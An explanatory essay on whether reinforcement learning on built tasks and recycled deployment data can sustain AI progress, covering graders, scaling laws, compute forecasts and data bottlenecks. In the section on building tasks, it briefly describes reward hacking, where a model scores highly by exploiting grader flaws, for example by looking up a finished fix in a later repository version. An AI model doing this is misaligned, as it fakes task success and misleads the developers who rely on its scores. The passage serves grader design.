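# Can reinforcement learning on realistic tasks and recycled deployment data sustain AI progress for decades?

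## The training loop and the claim that it can run for decades

AI companies train large language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of existing text and other data. It picks up much of what people have written about programming, tax law or chess, but gets little practice at using that knowledge. Much of the practice comes later, in reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

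The current wave of RL began in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that AI companies now also want to train models on filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records.

AI companies now improve their models in a loop. They find something a model does badly, build tasks that require that skill, train the model on them, release the result, study how people use it, and start again. Some people think this loop can keep raising capability for decades. Others expect it to become steadily more expensive, run short of useful data, or stall on work that nobody can turn into repeatable training tasks.

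An environment is the software setting in which a model acts during training, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. A task consists of an instruction to carry out in an environment and a grader, which is the test, program or judging model that scores an attempt. A copy of a spreadsheet program may host hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the task's pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts that succeed.

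### From a weakness to a weight update

Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering tasks to AI developers, assigns each task to a single engineer, who spends about a week on it. The engineer starts from a weakness in coding models. For example, models might repeatedly hardcode English phrases when they add a page to a multilingual application, instead of using its translation files. Mechanize lists a mistake of this kind among those it likes to find. The engineer picks a suitable repository, pins it to one version, and writes the sort of request a colleague might send. The request doesn't mention translation, because the task tests whether the model notices the convention on its own.

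The next step is the grader, for which Mechanize combines software tests with a judging model. Ordinary software tests can check that the page loads and that its text changes with the language setting. These tests are reliable, but they can only check what the request specifies, which pushes the engineer towards stilted, over-specified instructions. A judging model with a written rubric handles loose requests better but scores less consistently.

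Most of the week then goes into finding flaws in the grader. In one of the company's examples, the model was asked to push its work to the main branch. It made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there, but the grader checked only the original and gave a score of zero. Training on that score would teach the model nothing about programming. A grader can also score work too highly, which invites reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model may look up the finished fix in a later version of the same repository.

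Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the code-editor company trained a commercial coding model. Cursor took an existing open model, continued its pretraining on a large amount of code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the system picks a problem, has the model attempt it several times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's weights.

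Suppose the model attempts the translation task eight times and passes twice. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the group's average score is 0.25. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus that average, which is +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. The update makes the actions in the passing rollouts more probable and the actions in the failing ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

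If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Once the pass rate reaches about 70 percent, a company might drop the task for harder ones. Cursor never trains twice on the same prompt. Training this way uses up tasks, so a company has to keep finding new ones to continue.

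### Closing the loop

Once training has worked, the company deploys the model and begins to collect deployment data, which records how people used the model, what it did and how they responded. Cursor uses some of this data to train its model further. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that turns users' reactions into scores, updates the weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it.

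That shortcut needs huge numbers of users doing similar things, and it allows only one attempt at each real situation. The longer route is offline simulation, in which a model practises on a reconstruction of real conditions and can repeat an attempt without touching the real world. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain why a model cannot simply practise on live email or banking sites. Every attempt would write to a real account, nobody could reset the account between tries, and the true state of the system would stay hidden behind the screen. They instead rebuild the application around a database they own. A thousand rollouts can then start from the same state, and the grader can check what changed in the database instead of judging a screenshot.

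Pandya and colleagues also close a small loop. They read each graded rollout twice, once for faults in the simulation and once for faults in the model, and they repair the simulation before they attribute failures to the model. These failures come from practice runs, not from customers. A failure from customer use is harder to recreate because the customer has to be simulated too, and Jackson and colleagues remark that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it.

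The last step carries the gains into the next model. Part of this step is data recycling, which turns deployment data and earlier rollouts into training material. Barber and Denain report that companies already reuse successful rollouts as worked examples in later training. The other part is distillation, which trains one model to match the outputs or predictions of another model, or of the same model given more information. Distillation from large models into small ones is routine. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) proposes it as the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year.

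*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes a newer idea, distilling experience. After a long session on someone's project, a model still has the whole record in its context. Developers then train the same model, without the record, to match the predictions it makes with the record. This gives a training signal at every word instead of one score per rollout. It needs no grader, but the model must have learned the right lessons during the session.

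Then the loop starts again. The new model sometimes passes tasks that the old one never passed, so those tasks become usable for training, and the engineers look for harder ones.

Companies run some of these steps better than others. Building tasks and training on them with RL is already an industry, but the same essay criticizes the labs for throwing away most of their deployment data, even though 30 to 50 percent of their compute goes to serving users. Its boldest proposal, which it labels speculative, is that models should write their own simulations of what they encounter in deployment and practice in them offline. A forecast of decades of progress from the full loop therefore depends partly on steps that companies have barely started.

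### The claim in five premises

Set out in full, the long-run claim needs all of the following.

1. Companies can go on identifying valuable skills that their models lack.
2. They can build tasks for those skills, with environments that allow repeated attempts and graders that can tell good work from bad.
3. Training on the tasks improves the skill in real use as well as the score.
4. Each round lowers the cost of the next, through transfer (improvement on tasks that were not in the training set, caused by training on others) and through automation of task-building itself.
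5. The inputs keep growing: compute, money, expert labour and deployment data.

The first three premises are enough for one turn of the loop, and they plainly hold in coding. Outside coding, the second is the most open to doubt. The essay on Patel's site argues that a domain must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attack the same situation in parallel. Nobody can replay an election or a lawsuit a thousand times with small variations, and either may take months or years to produce a result. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that for much economic activity, no simulator could supply the needed data in advance, because the data consists of what buyers and rivals do once a product reaches the market.

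Reed also questions the third premise. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test of bug-fixing. Training against such graders can keep raising scores for a long time without improving the work as much.

How long the loop lasts depends on the fourth and fifth premises taken together. The number of skills a company adds in a year is roughly its spending divided by the cost of adding one skill. If spending and cost per skill both double every two years, the company adds the same number of skills each year. If cost per skill stays flat, the number doubles along with spending. If cost per skill rises faster than spending, the loop slows down even though every step still works.

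Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks, much as pretraining on varied text once did. They made the prediction in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, written for Mechanize, which sells training tasks. They estimated that the training would require around 10,000 years of task time, measured by how long people would need to do the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025, had trained on about six years' worth.

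Patel drew the opposite lesson from the companies' purchases. He argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if the companies expected models to generalise well or learn on the job, they would not need to train them beforehand to make PowerPoint slides like a consultant. The purchases suggest this but don't establish it, since a company might pay for slide-making tasks merely to improve this year's product. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is optimistic overall about continued progress, but it also says that generalisation from RL seems fairly limited.

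The automation half of the fourth premise is better supported. Mechanize's engineers already write little code themselves and mostly direct coding agents that build tests and read transcripts. Better models make these engineers faster, but it is unclear whether those gains will outpace the growing difficulty of the tasks. Mechanize itself expects future tasks to need whole teams.

On the fifth premise, Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company can lack quantity (more data of a kind it already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) or coverage (skills absent from its data). Today much of the improvement in quality comes from paying experts and from copying software that people have already built. These sources can't supply examples above the level of the best humans, so beyond that level AI systems must construct better examples than any that exist.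 Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

### Expert systems or an engine

In an August 2025 essay, AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of the progress people credit to better algorithms really comes from better data. He compared buying expert-made examples and tasks to building the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, for which engineers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. If frontier models need this much hand-made material, he reasoned, they still lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence must have. He thought that covering every human skill this way would cost an enormous amount, take a very long time, and be unlikely to suddenly produce superintelligence. The spending on experts had led him to move his own forecasts later.

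A later commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted this view as reasonable but set out the opposite one. In that view, the companies have built a pipeline that finds economically valuable skills, makes training material for them and adds it to the next big training run. This pipeline might automate most jobs within about a decade, and then new jobs as they appear, while remaining far less efficient than a human brain. The commenter added that each new skill might need less training than the last, because models already generalise a little (Claude was getting better at the game Pokémon without having trained on it), and that the pipeline was starting to automate itself. If this wasn't enough, the commenter argued, faster AI research should bring the next paradigm within years.

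Both sides describe a process that adds skills piece by piece, and both call it inefficient, but they disagree about the fourth premise. The comparison with expert systems is weakest on that premise, because a rule written for diagnosing infections did not help anyone write the next rule, whereas a model trained on coding tasks can help build more tasks. Millidge's worry still holds if that help is small compared with the work left to cover. Another participant doubted the training loop for a different reason, arguing that a project is more than a bundle of tasks, so a model could pass every task in a job and still be unable to do the job.

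The commenter gave "substantial weight" to the second hypothesis but did not claim to know which was right. They asked for numbers on how much it would cost to treat every major occupation as companies now treat maths and coding, how fast that cost will fall, how far the gains spread, and whether they are spreading further over time. The reply's last argument, about a new paradigm, supports a different claim. If AI researchers discover a learning method with far better sample efficiency (more improvement from a given amount of experience), as Forethought expects, progress continues but the loop no longer sustains it.

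### Three meanings of "continue for decades"

The weakest version of the claim is that the loop delivers some gain every year. Training models to use one more obscure accounting package each year would be enough to make it true. It would be false if companies kept building tasks and training on them for a full year and the new models did no better than the old ones on newly written tasks of any kind.

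A steady rate of gain is a much stronger claim, and testing it requires a fixed measure. Companies' own tests seldom provide one. Cursor, for example, rewrites its benchmark as its users' habits change, and the third version more than doubled the size of the typical task. On a fixed measure, a lasting slowdown would refute this reading if spending had stayed on its earlier path. If spending had flattened first, the slowdown would show only that the fifth premise had failed. One disappointing model is weak evidence either way. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) expects companies always to botch their largest training runs to some extent, because by the time they can train well at one scale they have moved to the next. Past trends already include the effects of such errors, so fixing the latest ones is a poor reason to expect an unusually large gain.

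The third reading is that the gains eventually reach most human work. It is independent of the second, because progress could be steady but confined to software, or slow and uneven but still cover the economy in forty years. It would be refuted if models stayed poor at a large class of work after many years of serious investment and wide deployment. Running a business, trying court cases and managing people are the obvious candidates. Even Barnett and colleagues doubt that their favoured kind of training, in which models rebuild existing software, would automate all labour.

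Reed denies that AI systems confined to a data centre could quickly become good at everything, and he expects capability to come from a long, slow process of deployment and data collection. He is objecting to speed and simulation, and he comes close to endorsing a decades-long loop, provided that customers hand over their data.

Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the claim. Theory can show how returns must behave under certain assumptions, but it cannot establish that those assumptions will hold in 2040. A controlled experiment can tie a gain to one cause, so it can test the third premise and the transfer half of the fourth. But it usually covers one model over days or weeks, so it cannot show what a twentieth round would add. Deployed products show how the loop performs with real users, but on measures the company chose. Cost records test whether rounds get cheaper. Market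 records show what companies will pay for tasks and private data, which reflects their beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. Only trends cover multiple years, and they mix the loop's effects with those of bigger models, better chips and new algorithms. The trend for RL on language models goes back only to o1, and companies increased their RL spending throughout, so it includes no period that shows how the loop performs with constant inputs.

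## What theory says about returns and limits

### Information per attempt

A pass/fail grader returns one fact about each rollout, and a fact is worth more the harder it was to predict. If a model passes a task with probability p, the score carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the result of a fair coin toss. A pass rate of 50 percent gives 1 bit. At 10 percent the figure is 0.47, at 1 percent about 0.08, and at 0.1 percent about 0.01. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model passes 99 percent of the time also yields only 0.08 bits. RL therefore has little to work with at either extreme, and the upper one is a nuisance for a company trying to turn a good success rate into a dependable one.

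*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model gains from pretraining and from RL. In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token (a word or part of a word) every time, and gains −log₂ p bits if it had given that token probability p. A model that knows nothing gains about 16 bits from each token, since it has roughly 100,000 to choose from. Late in pretraining it can guess much of what comes next, and Ord estimates that it then gains about 3 bits per token. In RL, the model must write a whole rollout before it gets a single score. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a competition maths problem, which works out at less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guessed that each attempt takes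 a million tokens of output. On those tasks, RL offers something like a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

Patel also argues that RL teaches a model little when its pass rate is very low. Suppose a model has one chance in 100,000 of giving the right answer. Showing it the answer would supply 16.6 bits of information. Marking its guess right or wrong supplies only about 0.0002 bits on average, because the mark is almost always "wrong". Pretraining therefore has to raise the pass rate to a workable level before RL can do much. This is consistent with some AI companies requiring a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent on the tasks they buy.

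RL's success looks odd given these figures, and Beren Millidge tries to explain it in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He writes that RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps, and that strong gains sometimes appear within ten. His explanation is that most of the information in pretraining helps the model predict every word of every document, and few of those words bear on whether it can fix a bug. A pass/fail score carries much less information, but all of it is about the task. Ord had already conceded part of this point, writing that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom is.

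Millidge supports his explanation by comparing RL with training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts token by token. Imitation appears to restore pretraining's dense signal, but in practice it works less well than RL, so he concludes that the amount of information can't be what matters. The comparison is weaker than it appears because the model wrote those tokens itself, and the only new information in them is that these attempts passed and others failed. Imitation therefore uses roughly the same scarce information as RL, and it discards the failures. His claim that some bits are worth more than others doesn't depend on this comparison.

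The same explanation implies a limit. Millidge accepts that RL supplies few bits, and he infers that it can move a model's weights only a short distance, though in a very precise direction. It can therefore sharpen a skill that the model almost has, but it can't teach language from scratch. Developers bring models close enough for RL to work through mid-training, an extra round of pretraining on material that resembles the behaviour they want. Ord similarly expects RL to produce great depth in the skills it targets and little breadth beyond them, as happened with DeepMind's game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually impeded learning another. If both are right, the loop has to supply tasks for most skills separately, and transfer between skills will only modestly reduce the work needed in later rounds.

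Graders can supply more than one bit per rollout. Ten yes/no checks provide up to 10 bits if they are independent and the model passes each half the time. Real checks overlap, so the true figure is lower. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Developers can also score intermediate steps, or use self-distillation to get a signal at every token. Forethought thinks that rewarding each step could greatly increase the data obtained from each task, but it counts this as a one-time gain, not a source of continuing growth.

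Longer tasks, however, reduce the number of rollouts a company can run. Ord cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. If tokens per rollout grow at the same rate, a company whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year can run about a quarter fewer rollouts each year. Newer hardware may reverse that decline. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, the number of possible rollouts would rise by about 40 percent a year, even as tasks lengthen.

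### Two laws of return

Counting bits gives an upper limit on learning, not a rate of return. For that, researchers fit curves to actual training runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a saturating law:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C, on held-out tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

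With B = 1, the share of the possible gain is 1/(1 + Cmid/C). This is 50 percent when compute equals Cmid, 91 percent at ten times Cmid, and 99 percent at a hundred times Cmid. Going from ten to a hundred times Cmid takes nine times as much compute as all the training before it and adds 8 percentage points. A larger B brings the plateau sooner. With B = 2, ten times Cmid already gives 99 percent.

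Part of this saturation comes from the measure. A pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and Khatri and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve partly because others had used such curves for bounded scores. A model could keep improving after reaching the maximum score on the test.

*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) derives a plateau from the training rule of GRPO, a common form of RL based on group averages, instead of fitting one to data. The paper summarises the model by its expected reward p and assumes that p has a stable resting value p*. Close to p*, the gap between the two shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, so equal stretches of training remove equal fractions of the remaining gap. The derivation explains how a run settles but doesn't show that a plateau must exist, because it assumes the resting value. The one-number summary is exact only for very simple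 models, and the derivation covers only a single fixed reward signal.

The rival law is log-linear:

R(C) = R0 + b log₁₀(C/Cref)

Cref is a reference amount of compute, R0 is now the score at that amount, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If b is 5 percentage points, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds 5 points, and so does going from 10 to 100. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but the curve never levels off. For a pass rate, the law must eventually fail, since the score would otherwise pass 100 percent.

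The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so a short run cannot distinguish the two laws. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why both fit. In its account, a model picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out, and RL makes the rewarded strategies more likely. Once execution has stopped improving, the score depends only on the probability of picking a valid strategy, and both laws approximate the rise in that probability. The error bound grows with the square of the range covered and stays below 1 percent when the probability moves by up to 30 percentage points.

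Cheng and colleagues also extended two real runs to nearly twice the compute they had used for fitting. The run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code bent towards a plateau. A doubling is a very short test of either law, since twenty years of growth could multiply compute by millions, and their derivation does not justify extending either law that far.

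### One curve after another

Khatri and colleagues state their law for a fixed model and fixed training data, but the training loop changes both. When the model nears the ceiling on one set of tasks, the company builds another set and starts a new curve, so the total can keep growing in the long run even if progress on each set plateaus.

How fast the total grows depends on how the sets change. Suppose each set offers the same gain, and the company trains on each until it has 91 percent of that gain.

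- If every set needs the same compute, the total gain rises in proportion to the compute spent, which is far better than log-linear.
- If every set needs ten times as much compute as the last, the company completes about one more set for each tenfold increase in its compute. The total then follows the log-linear law, although every curve beneath it saturates.
- If each new set adds only half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, however many sets the company builds.

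Progress over decades therefore depends very little on the shape of a single curve and much more on the trend in cost and value from one set to the next, which is the fourth premise of the long-run claim. In the third case, the claim of steady gains would be false even if compute were free.

Gains from successive sets may also fail to accumulate. In Cheng and colleagues' theoretical model, training an AI system on one kind of problem changes which strategies it is most likely to use on others. If none of those strategies work on another task, its success rate there falls to zero in the theoretical limit. The effect was milder in their real models, which improved at maths but got worse on some other benchmarks. A company can prevent this by mixing old tasks into each new round, but every round then needs extra training to preserve the gains from all the earlier ones.

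The ceiling also depends partly on the training method. Khatri and colleagues raised theirs substantially by fixing a small numerical mismatch, so engineers can sometimes raise the ceiling without building new tasks. Such fixes don't remove the need for a suitable starting model. On Millidge's account, RL can't learn from a new set of tasks until mid-training has made success reasonably common, and mid-training needs examples of the new behaviour. A long succession of curves therefore requires a continuing supply of data as well as compute.

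### Twenty years of compute

Under the log-linear law, a forecast requires only the gain per tenfold increase in compute and the number of such increases. If compute grows g-fold a year, there are 20 × log₁₀ g tenfold increases in twenty years.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. At 2.5-fold a year, the capacity added each quarter would grow by 8.0 orders of magnitude in twenty years. The estimate covers AI chips sold worldwide for every purpose, so it is only a stand-in for RL compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown faster, at fivefold a year since 2020. A leading company can outpace the growth in worldwide capacity for a while by taking a larger share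 of the world's chips or by moving compute from other uses into RL. Neither can sustain the extra growth for twenty years, because a company's share of the world's chips and RL's share of its compute can't exceed 100 percent.

The low case assumes that spending stops growing and only the chips improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a historical improvement of about 30 percent a year in computing power per dollar. At that rate, computing power grows by 2.3 steps in twenty years. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent) raises the total to about 3.5 steps.

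| Yearly growth in compute | Multiple after 20 years | Tenfold steps | Steps if efficiency also doubles every year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3-fold | 190 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| 1.49-fold | 2,900 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 2.5-fold for six years, then 1.49-fold | 65,000 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 2.5-fold throughout | 91 million | 8.0 | 14.0 |

A model that scores 40 percent on a fixed test and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute would, after twenty years, score 80 percent in the fastest case and about 51 percent in the slowest, not counting efficiency gains. It would gain a constant 2 points a year in the fastest case and 0.6 in the slowest. Under this law, steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying. If a company added the same amount of compute each year, its yearly gains would shrink.

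The fastest case is hard to believe without an economic transformation. If chips improve 49 percent a year, growing compute 2.5-fold a year requires spending to grow 68 percent a year. Epoch AI expected yearly capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. At 68 percent growth, it would exceed today's gross world product in about nine years. Spending could reach that level only if AI had already made the economy far larger, so the loop would have to produce the economic growth that funds it.

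Efficiency gains affect the growth of effective compute more than any plausible dispute about chips. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, they add six tenfold steps in effective compute over twenty years. If chips also improve 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year, slightly faster than in the 2.5-fold case with no efficiency gains. If the efficiency gains stop after five years, they add only 1.5 steps. They may also depend on growth in compute, since some algorithms help only in large training runs. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. Halving the rate in the table would cut the six extra steps to three.

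Under the saturating law, the same gains do much less for a fixed set of tasks. A company that has already used ten times Cmid has at most 9 percent of the possible improvement left, whether through more chips or better methods. The benefit comes from reaching each plateau sooner and moving on to new tasks. Eight tenfold increases in effective compute are enough for about 26 more sets of tasks if each set needs twice as much compute as the last, but only eight if each needs ten times as much.

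### Data ceilings and the paradigm tax

This arithmetic does not account for a shortage of good data. In a September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought concluded that shortages would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. The argument is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research inside a data centre and each generation speeds up work on the next, while hardware stays roughly fixed.

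Forethought considers shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage separately, and dismisses quantity most quickly. It argues that better software means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so software progress doesn't depend on a growing supply of data, and that researchers can reuse one dataset across many experiments.

Raising data quality is harder. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that companies can easily derive from experts and finished software. AI systems might get past this ceiling by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. Forethought expects progress beyond it because people can often set and check problems they can't solve, so a model given such a problem could produce a solution that no human could have written.

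The coverage problem is called the paradigm tax. Current models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. If an AI system invents a replacement, none of that material will exist for the new design. One paper describing it won't be enough, because models need far more examples than people do to master an idea. AI systems that do research might therefore match humans on existing techniques but do worse than them on techniques the systems invent. To close that gap, they must generate a large and varied body of examples or find ways to learn from fewer.

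Forethought uses a numerical example to explain why a data bottleneck would slow progress only once. Suppose AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the bottleneck makes everything take 50 percent longer, the stages take six months and one and a half months. The second stage still takes a quarter as long as the first, so progress accelerates just as much, because human examples are missing at both stages and their absence slows both equally.

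The argument holds if the handicap is the same at each stage, and still holds if the handicap grows somewhat. In Forethought's example, the first stage is slowed 1.5-fold, and the second would have to be slowed sixfold before the acceleration disappeared. But that margin comes from assuming a dramatic speed-up to begin with. If the two stages would otherwise have taken ten and nine months, a handicap that grew by about 11 percent would cancel the acceleration.

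Whether the handicap grows probably depends on how well the work can be checked. In maths and programming, a computer can often verify work that is far better than any human's. For a business plan or a programme of experiments, graders may become less reliable the further the work goes beyond what humans can judge. Forethought considers the possibility that quality gets steadily harder to improve as it nears the human ceiling. That would be good news, because past trends would already include the slowdown and crossing the ceiling would end it. Forethought gives less attention to the possibility that difficulty keeps rising above the ceiling, which would weaken its conclusion.

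Forethought names one obstacle that could "very plausibly" block the explosion. If algorithmic progress ran only half as fast with compute held constant, the number that determines whether progress accelerates would also halve. Forethought classes this as a compute bottleneck, so its optimism about data stands, but the obstacle still matters to whether progress continues.

In the essay, Forethought is also less optimistic about the years before AI matches human researchers. It says data shortages might significantly delay that point if RL continues to generalise poorly, because companies might have to build tasks for most parts of AI research one by one. Until then, the training loop has to work largely as it does now.

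### The premise about sample efficiency

Forethought's conclusion about the wider economy assumes that automated AI researchers will discover a way for AI to learn from no more real-world data than a person needs. AI companies would then not have to collect millions of examples for each occupation. A thousand workers recording their jobs for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. Without such a method, companies would still have to build tasks and demonstrations for each skill.

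Humans show that learning from little data is possible, and Forethought lists several ways AI might get there, including better training algorithms, synthetic data and models that learn within a long working session. It also answers the common objection that something developed on virtual tasks won't work outside them. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can learn both games. The Transformer was first used for text and later proved useful for images and robots. Learning methods seem to apply more widely than the skills they produce, but a method that works in many fields may still need a lot of data in each.

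In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He doubts that training has become much more sample efficient in recent years, and attributes most of the models' improvement to more and better data. Forethought also calls the record on sample efficiency unclear.

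Patel argues that larger models won't close the gap. In the standard formula for pretraining, a model's prediction error is a fixed part plus one term that shrinks with the number of parameters N and another that shrinks with the amount of data D:

L = E + a/N^α + d/D^β

An infinitely large model would reduce the model-size term to zero. The developer could then use less data, letting the data term grow until the total error was the same as before. With the values fitted in the best-known study, this would cut the data requirement by a factor of only about ten. People are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient, so matching them would take a different learning method, not just a larger model. The formula describes pretraining and doesn't limit what methods not yet invented could achieve.

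A reader's comment on Forethought's essay suggests that if AI research depends heavily on taste, AI systems may need human-level sample efficiency before they can start the explosion that is supposed to produce it. Taste is a sense of which experiments are worth running, and good researchers at a moving frontier must develop it from few examples. Forethought's essay partly answers this in its notes, suggesting that humans could keep handling the parts of research with little data, and that AI systems might make up for poor judgement with constant checking and a huge volume of work. That seems possible for finding cheaper ways to train existing designs, but more doubtful for inventing a new kind of learning, where researchers may have few successful examples to imitate.

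Reed also doubts that automated researchers would be good at finding new paradigms, as he told Transformer for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that AI research also lacks data, and that better sample efficiency can't help if the data doesn't exist yet. Much of what people know about designing experiments or running huge computing clusters is unwritten, and some of the knowledge needed depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he expects that the first round of training would fail and that developers would need time to learn how to use the recordings. He thinks delays like these could add several years. Forethought's 300 years of recorded experience would help with jobs that people already do well, but it wouldn't include the results of experiments that no one has run.

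## Experiments that add compute to reinforcement learning

### The ScaleRL study

Khatri and colleagues found the saturating law in experiments that kept the tasks fixed and increased the compute. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The researchers wanted a training recipe whose later results they could predict from its early ones, and they named the resulting recipe ScaleRL.

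Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems with checkable answers. Each training step used 48 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The researchers set aside another 1,000 problems from the same collection and measured the model's average pass rate on them every 100 steps. In most of the early runs, the model got through the training set in about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a long run spent most of its compute on problems the model had already seen.

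They first changed one design choice at a time in a standard recipe, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices and reverted each one in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they trained with the combined recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, which would take about seven weeks on 80 GPUs.

For that last run, they fitted the S-curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, when scores rise unusually fast. The fitted ceiling was a pass rate of 64.5 percent, and the second half of the run followed the curve closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100 percent when they fitted it to the same points, so the forecast depended on the type of curve as well as on having enough data. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, an S-curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the results well up to 45,000. From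 three repeats of a shorter run, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 2 percentage points.

Such forecasts work only for recipes that stay stable. The standard recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, by which time the system was cutting off more than 10% of rollouts for running too long.

Some changes raised the ceiling, and others only got the model there sooner:

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
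|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model's results with a sixth of the RL compute |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 52 to 61 percent in the standard recipe, but little change in the full recipe on the small model | No gain in the standard recipe |
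| Newer formula for turning scores into weight changes | Higher in the standard recipe, similar in the full one | Faster in the full recipe |
| Generating rollouts continuously during training | About the same | Much faster |
| More rollouts per problem, with fewer problems per batch | About the same | About the same |

The two rounds of tests gave partly different results. The arithmetic fix and the newer formula both raised the standard recipe's ceiling, but removing either one from the full recipe barely lowered that recipe's ceiling. Khatri and colleagues kept both because they make training more robust. For example, the arithmetic fix helped the larger model.

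Fixing the training recipe can therefore raise a performance plateau without new tasks, but only up to a point. Once the recipe was good, most further changes on the small model affected only how fast it learned, and most of the remaining ways to raise the plateau, such as larger models and longer rollouts, required a lot of compute.

The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves are weak evidence about other kinds of work. Scores on a separate competition exam also rose. With small batches, however, scores on outside tests stagnated early while the held-out pass rate kept climbing, so a company that tracked only the pass rate would have paid for gains that didn't carry over to its users' work.

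### How far the curves can be trusted

Cheng and colleagues checked whether fitted curves also predict scores on other kinds of work. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. When they extended these runs to nearly twice the compute, the predictions held up well for maths and for the average across tests but were less reliable for coding and planning. It is unknown where the maths predictions would fail.

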